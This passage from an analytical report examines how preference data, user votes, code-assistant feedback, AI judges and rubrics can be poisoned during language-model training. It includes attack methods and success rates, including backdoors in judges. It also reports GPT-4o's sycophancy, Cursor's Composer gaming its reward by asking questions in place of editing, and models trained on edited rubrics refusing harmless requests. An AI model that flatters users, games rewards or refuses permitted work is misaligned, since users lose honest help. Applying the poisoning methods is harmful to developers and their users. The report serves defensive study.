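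*MUBox* (2025) tested several unlearning methods on image classifiers, using the full list of poisoned items. Three methods undid the effect of ordinary flipped labels but left backdoors working. Another no longer preserved the model's general accuracy once the number of items to unlearn rose from 2,500 to 5,000. Schoepf and Foster designed their method for cases where the developer has found only part of the poison. They report that it lowers accuracy by 1.41 percentage points on average, compared with 5.68 for the method it builds on.

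None of these tests involved a language model trained on preference labels. They do suggest that an unlearning method's success with general errors is a poor predictor of whether it will remove a backdoor, and a developer can't check whether the backdoor is gone without knowing the trigger.

### Weights that are already public

If a developer runs the model on its own computers, it can replace a faulty version for every user on the same day. This is much like Amazon deleting a review, except that building the replacement takes much longer. Replacing the model doesn't undo what it has already told people, just as deleting a review doesn't cancel the sales it led to.

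A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot replace every copy. Anyone can download OLMo 2, so even if AllenAI released a corrected version, existing copies would still answer some harmful requests that end with "no more than 50 words". People also adapt the models they download, and the developer has no list of who has done so. If the flaw were a planted backdoor, a public warning would help honest users replace their copies, but other attackers could also learn from it what to look for in the copies that remain.

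*Preference Instability in Reward Models* warns that someone could put a poisoned reward model in a public repository, where other developers would adopt it without knowing it was poisoned. Each of them might then use it to train a new language model, and deleting the original file would not repair those models.

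## What changes when the labels come from users or AI judges?

Vetting, contracts and random assignment protect preference labels only if a company hires the labelers. Many chatbots also collect feedback, such as thumbs up and thumbs down, from anyone with an account. These users write their own prompts and can test whether the model has changed after the next update. Rating a chatbot's answers may also be free, whereas a fake reviewer on Amazon has to order the product.

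The remaining obstacle is that users can't write the answers they rate. Researchers have also tended to assume that millions of people's votes outweigh any one person's, and that training on feedback changes a model's tone more than its knowledge.

### Planting a falsehood with votes

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tests an attack by an ordinary user who chooses the prompts and the votes but can't edit a response or touch the training data. The attacker writes a prompt that makes the model about equally likely to state a fact or a chosen falsehood, then votes for the falsehood and against the fact. The balance matters because the attacker can't vote for a falsehood the model never states, and training can hardly make a response more likely if the model already gives it every time.

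The team trained Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and checked the results on Qwen 2.5, which is the same size. They mainly used Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which, unlike DPO, learns from single responses marked good or bad. As in DPO, let r be the logarithm of a response's current probability divided by its probability before training. Training on a thumbs up lowers the loss

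1 − σ(β(r − z))

where β is a constant and z measures how far the model's answers to that prompt have moved overall. The loss falls as r rises, so the response becomes more likely. A thumbs down reverses the sign of β and makes the response less likely.

In the standard test, 200 of the 2,000 training examples (10%) came from the attacker. The rest came from a public dataset that stood in for honest users. A comparison test used a more powerful attacker who could write the training examples directly.

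| Attack | Model picks the attacker's answer in a multiple-choice question | Model gives the attacker's answer to an open question |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker writes the training examples | 97% | 93% |
| Votes only, made-up animal | 51% | Attack failed |
| The same, with the target question added to the prompt | 65% | Attack failed |
| Votes only, false financial news | 81% | Attack failed |
| Votes only, insecure computer code | 53% | 60% |
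| Votes only, made-up animal, trained with DPO | 11% | 5% |

Before the attack, the model picked the falsehood about the animal 5% of the time and the false financial news 34% of the time. Its score on a short test of general knowledge fell slightly, from 63.2% to 62.9% when the attacker wrote the examples and to about 60% when the attacker only voted.

The multiple-choice results overstate the danger, because people mostly ask chatbots open-ended questions. When the poisoning consisted only of votes, the model kept giving its original answers to open-ended questions about the animal and the financial news, even with 2,000 of 5,000 examples poisoned. In a preliminary run with 5,000 of 10,000 examples poisoned, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. It was easier to make the model write insecure code. The researchers think this is because it could already write such code, so the votes only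 had to strengthen an existing tendency.

Hillel and colleagues describe the DPO results as comparable to KTO's, although DPO's numbers are much lower. It is also unclear whether the 11% is the final rate or the increase over the untrained model.

The financial-news test gives some evidence on whether an attacker needs a fixed number of false judgements or a fixed share of the data. One hundred poisoned examples were enough for a statistically significant effect, and the model still picked the false news 73% of the time when the researchers mixed those 100 with 10,000 clean ones. But the clean examples were general conversations and probably included little about the stock market. On a real service, many people ask about share prices, and their votes would count against a false headline. Nobody else asks about an invented animal, so an attacker would face less opposition to false claims about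 one.

The researchers did not test a commercial company's training. They tried their prompts on GPT-5, which produced the attacker's text 43% of the time, but they could not train it on the votes, so this shows only that a strong model follows such prompts.

### Getting the votes into the training data

One person casting a vote every half minute can cast 200 false votes in less than two hours, but they affect the model only if the developer trains on them. Suppose a chatbot receives 5 million votes a week and the developer trains on a random 100,000 of them, or 2%. On average, only four of the 200 false votes would be included. To get 200 included, the attacker would have to cast 10,000, which would take about 83 hours by hand or require a program that gets past the site's bot detection. The developer's sampling limits an attacker in much the same way as random assignment does, except that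 the attacker can choose the topic of every vote.

Developers don't always sample at random. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trains the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta first filters users' conversations for privacy and safety, then drops prompts that are too similar to one another, so two hundred versions of the same prompt might shrink to a handful. It also limits any one character to 3% of the sample. An attacker could vary the wording, but the prompts would still need enough in common for their effects to add up.

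Meta then gives conversations to trained annotators, who rank alternative responses, and their rankings are the main reward signal. Meta also discards pairs whose responses differ too much in length or number of emojis, so that the model doesn't learn to favour superficial features. This filter would hinder an attacker who wanted longer answers, although Meta designed it for honest annotators.

Meta tried five user signals, including emoji reactions and written comments. It kept two, thumbs up and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes, and used them only to select examples for fine-tuning. A false vote can therefore affect Meta's models, but less directly than an annotator's false label. Nie and colleagues found user signals noisy even after extensive filtering, and say it is still an open question how to use them well in reinforcement learning.

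The contractors who rate real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI have a similar role. When developers work this way, a hostile user can supply the prompt but not the label, so the attack depends on a paid annotator approving the falsehood.

### Attacks on code assistants

Programming tools collect feedback without asking for it, by recording whether a user accepts, dismisses or corrects a suggestion. A correction is much more useful to an attacker than a thumbs up, because it lets the attacker write the text that the model learns from.

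Sun, Du and colleagues (2024), in *FDI*, worked out how to attack such tools through bot accounts that agree to share their data. The attacker reads the company's documentation to learn how it uses feedback, then submits batches of examples that follow different rules and sees which ones affect the product. This reveals some of the company's filters. One real filter rejects code with syntax errors, for example, so the attacker learns to submit code that runs. After the next update, the attacker asks the tool N suitable questions. If the planted code never appears, the researchers put the success rate below 1/N and count the attack as a failure. (Strictly, no hits in 100 tries is still compatible with a success rate of up to about 3%.)

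Researchers tested two kinds of coding assistant built from published designs. One looked up earlier users' corrections and added them to the prompt. Planted corrections made it suggest code that ran remote commands or displayed spam, without any further training. The other regularly retrained on feedback, and a small number of planted examples gave it a backdoor that inserted vulnerabilities and advertisements. Existing defences did not work against these attacks. Neither assistant was a commercial product, so the tests don't show how well a company's own filters would work.

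Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its Composer model on users' reactions and can release a new version every five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues. An attacker could see the same day whether an attack had worked, sooner than an Amazon seller can judge a fake-review campaign. But honest users' reactions enter training just as often, and Cursor tests each version before release.

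The volume of feedback also protects Cursor if an attack's success depends on the share of feedback that is false. Cursor says that Tab, its code completion feature, handles more than 400 million requests a day, so 10,000 false reactions would make up 0.0025% of one day's requests. Volume helps less if an attacker needs only a fixed number of examples on a rare subject.

Jackson and colleagues don't discuss hostile users, but they describe rewards that went wrong without any. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made to a user's code, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor noticed that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the reward. This kind of monitoring catches a broad change in behaviour, but probably not a backdoor that affects one user in a million.

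### ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025

A much more public case involved honest votes. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, encourage their anger and urge them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

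A small change in weights can change which answer wins. Suppose a frank answer scores one point higher than a flattering one on the main signal, but two points lower on users' votes. With 80% of the weight on the main signal and 20% on the votes, the frank answer wins by 0.8 to 0.4. With a 60/40 split, the flattering answer wins by 0.8 to 0.6, even though the votes haven't changed. OpenAI's account doesn't include the real weights.

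Before the release, some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's automated tests and a small user trial both looked good. Such trials use thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as one of their measures. The same kind of vote therefore helped to train the model and to approve its release, so an attacker who could cast enough false votes might influence both.

OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday 27 April. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It could do this quickly because the flattery was obvious and the old model was still available. A planted backdoor might go unnoticed through several updates, leaving no clean recent version to restore.

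The episode is good evidence that user feedback can change a widely used model without the developer's tests catching it, but weak evidence that a few attackers could do the same, because a very large number of ChatGPT's roughly 500 million weekly users cast the votes for flattery. OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and it called its explanation an early assessment, so no one can say how much the votes contributed.

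Honest votes can reward worse things than flattery, such as unsafe answers. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), which found that user feedback is a noisy training signal, reproduces a real conversation in which a user praised a model for answers that broke its safety rules. The user may simply have been pleased to get them. Removing every fake account would still leave that praise in the data.

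OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It later promised to test for flattery before each release and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch. Long-term satisfaction should be harder to fake than a thumbs up, because an attacker would have to keep each account active for longer.

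### Rewards that a program can check

Some training uses no opinions, such as GRPO when a program checks the answers. Suppose a model writes eight answers to a sum and two are right. If right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the average is 0.25. Training makes the right answers more likely because they score 0.75 above the average, and the wrong ones less likely because they score 0.25 below it.

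Someone who writes the problems could still enter a wrong solution. If one of the eight answers matched the wrong solution, it would score 0.875 above the new average, and the two right answers would fall 0.125 below it. The wrong solution would affect every answer the model wrote to that problem. But the developer can work out the sum again because, unlike a preference, it has a right answer.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* treats this method as essentially immune to false preference labels but doesn't test the claim. It cites one exception, when computers outside the developer's control generate the model's answers. Dishonest operators of those computers can then poison the training through the answers.

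### Poisoning an AI judge

A program can't check whether an answer is tactful, so many developers use another language model to judge. This AI judge reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one using a rubric, a written list of what counts as good. Its picks can replace annotators' preference labels in DPO or in training a reward model.

In a project with 300 annotators, each gives about 0.3% of the labels, while a single AI judge may give all of them. But a judge trained for the job has its own training data, which an attacker can poison. *BadJudge* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a backdoor. The attacker wants a high score for a chatbot, much as an Amazon seller wants five stars, and trains the chatbot to put a secret word in every answer. The poisoned examples teach the judge to give top marks to answers containing that word.

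The researchers poisoned 10% of 100,000 training examples for a judge with 7 billion parameters. They compared attackers with three levels of access, using 80 test questions.

| What the attacker controls | Average score out of 5, before and after | Answers with the top score, before and after | Wins against another model in direct comparisons, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text, as when someone plants it on the web | 1.3 → 2.3 | 0% → 1% | 19% → 31% |
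| The text and the labels, like a dishonest annotator | 1.4 → 3.0 | 0% → 25% | 28% → 25% |
| The text, the labels and which examples to poison | 1.5 → 4.9 | 0% → 94% | 23% → 95% |

Tong and colleagues stress that an attacker with the greatest access can raise the average score from 1.4 to 4.6 by poisoning just 1% of the examples. That attacker poisons only examples that deserved less than the top score, so only the secret word accounts for their high scores. A dishonest annotator can't select examples this way. In direct comparisons, which are the closest match to preference labels, the annotator's 10,000 poisoned examples didn't help the attacker's chatbot at all. They also cut the judge's accuracy on ordinary comparisons from 79% to 44%, which a developer would notice.

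The defence that worked best was simply to average the judge's weights with those of another judge trained from the same starting model. After averaging, the secret word no longer earned the top score in any of the 80 tests. This worked even though the second judge was poisoned too, and the developer didn't need to know the word.

The experiment measured only the judge's scores. If a developer used the poisoned judge for reinforcement learning, the backdoor might have no effect, because the new model would rarely write the secret word that the judge rewards.

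### Editing the rubric

Someone who can edit an AI judge's rubric doesn't need to poison any data. In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) looked for edits that would make a judge worse on one targeted kind of question while it still passed the developer's usual benchmark.

The researchers asked a language model to keep improving the rubric and showed it the judge's mistakes. The mistakes on the benchmark were real, but on the target questions the researchers presented correct decisions as mistakes, so the model's revisions made the rubric worse there. They then discarded any rubric that scored below the original on a separate set of benchmark questions, and chose the one that did the most damage on the target questions.

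The table shows how often the judge, a model with 14 billion parameters, agreed with human preferences in four tests. The last column compares a bad rubric with dishonest annotators. If honest annotators are right a share a of the time and the edited rubric lowers this to b, the same drop would require this share of annotators to reverse every choice:

(a − b) / (2a − 1)

| Test | Benchmark accuracy, before and after | Target accuracy, before and after | Drop on the target with three judges voting | Share of annotators needed for the same drop |
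|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (Ultra-Real) | 72.8% → 73.2% | 61.9% → 52.4% | 5.8 points | 40% |
| Helpfulness (Ultra-Creative) | 72.8% → 72.1% | 59.1% → 54.5% | 4.1 points | 25% |
| Harmlessness (SafeRLHF-RMB) | 68.6% → 70.6% | 82.6% → 54.7% | 25.7 points | 43% |
| Harmlessness (Anthropic-SafeRLHF) | 67.4% → 69.1% | 69.8% → 62.7% | 7.0 points | 18% |

In the worst case, one edited rubric did as much damage on the target questions as 128 dishonest annotators out of 300.

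Taking a vote among three judges helped much less than taking one among three annotators. Colluding annotators rarely happen to judge the same pair, but three judges with the same bad rubric tend to make the same mistakes. The edited rubric also misled two models that the researchers had not used to develop it. Careful reading might not catch the problem, since people and AI models preferred the edited rubrics to the originals when they didn't know which was which.

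The researchers then trained small models with DPO on the judge's labels. On the target questions, models trained with the edited rubric beat models trained with the original in only 40% to 42% of direct comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. The language model that compared the answers had also written the rubric edits, but separate reward models gave similar results. Some of the trained models gave one-word answers when the user needed an explanation. Others refused harmless requests, and one rubric had treated not answering as the safest choice.

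But an attacker would have to be able to change the rubric, and few people can. The experiment also assumed that the attacker had sample questions with human preferences from both the benchmark and the target. Someone who can edit the rubric is more like an Amazon employee who can edit the rules for ranking products than a customer posting a review. A company can vet and monitor a few rubric editors much more closely than thousands of annotators, and it can keep a record of every edit.

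A well-meaning editor can cause a smaller version of the same problem. When Ding and colleagues improved rubrics using only the benchmark, accuracy on the target fell in three of the four tests, by up to 4.7 points, and rose by 2.4 points in the fourth.

Two reviews, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) and *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), warn that a bad rubric can cause lasting harm to the models trained with it. The first says that replacing the rubric afterwards can't reverse the harm. Both rely on the experiment by Ding and colleagues, so they don't add independent evidence. That experiment did not include an attempt to repair a model. A developer could repair one by having the judge relabel the same pairs with the old rubric and then repeating the training. That takes computing time, whereas replacing an annotator's labels means paying other people to redo them.

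The developer can also compare the labels from the old and new rubrics before training on them. In the worst of the four tests, accuracy fell by 27.9 points, so at least that share of the labels on the target questions must have changed. Even a small sample would reveal this if it included target questions. Honest edits to a rubric also change labels, so the developer would still need some trustworthy human judgements to tell whether the new labels were better.
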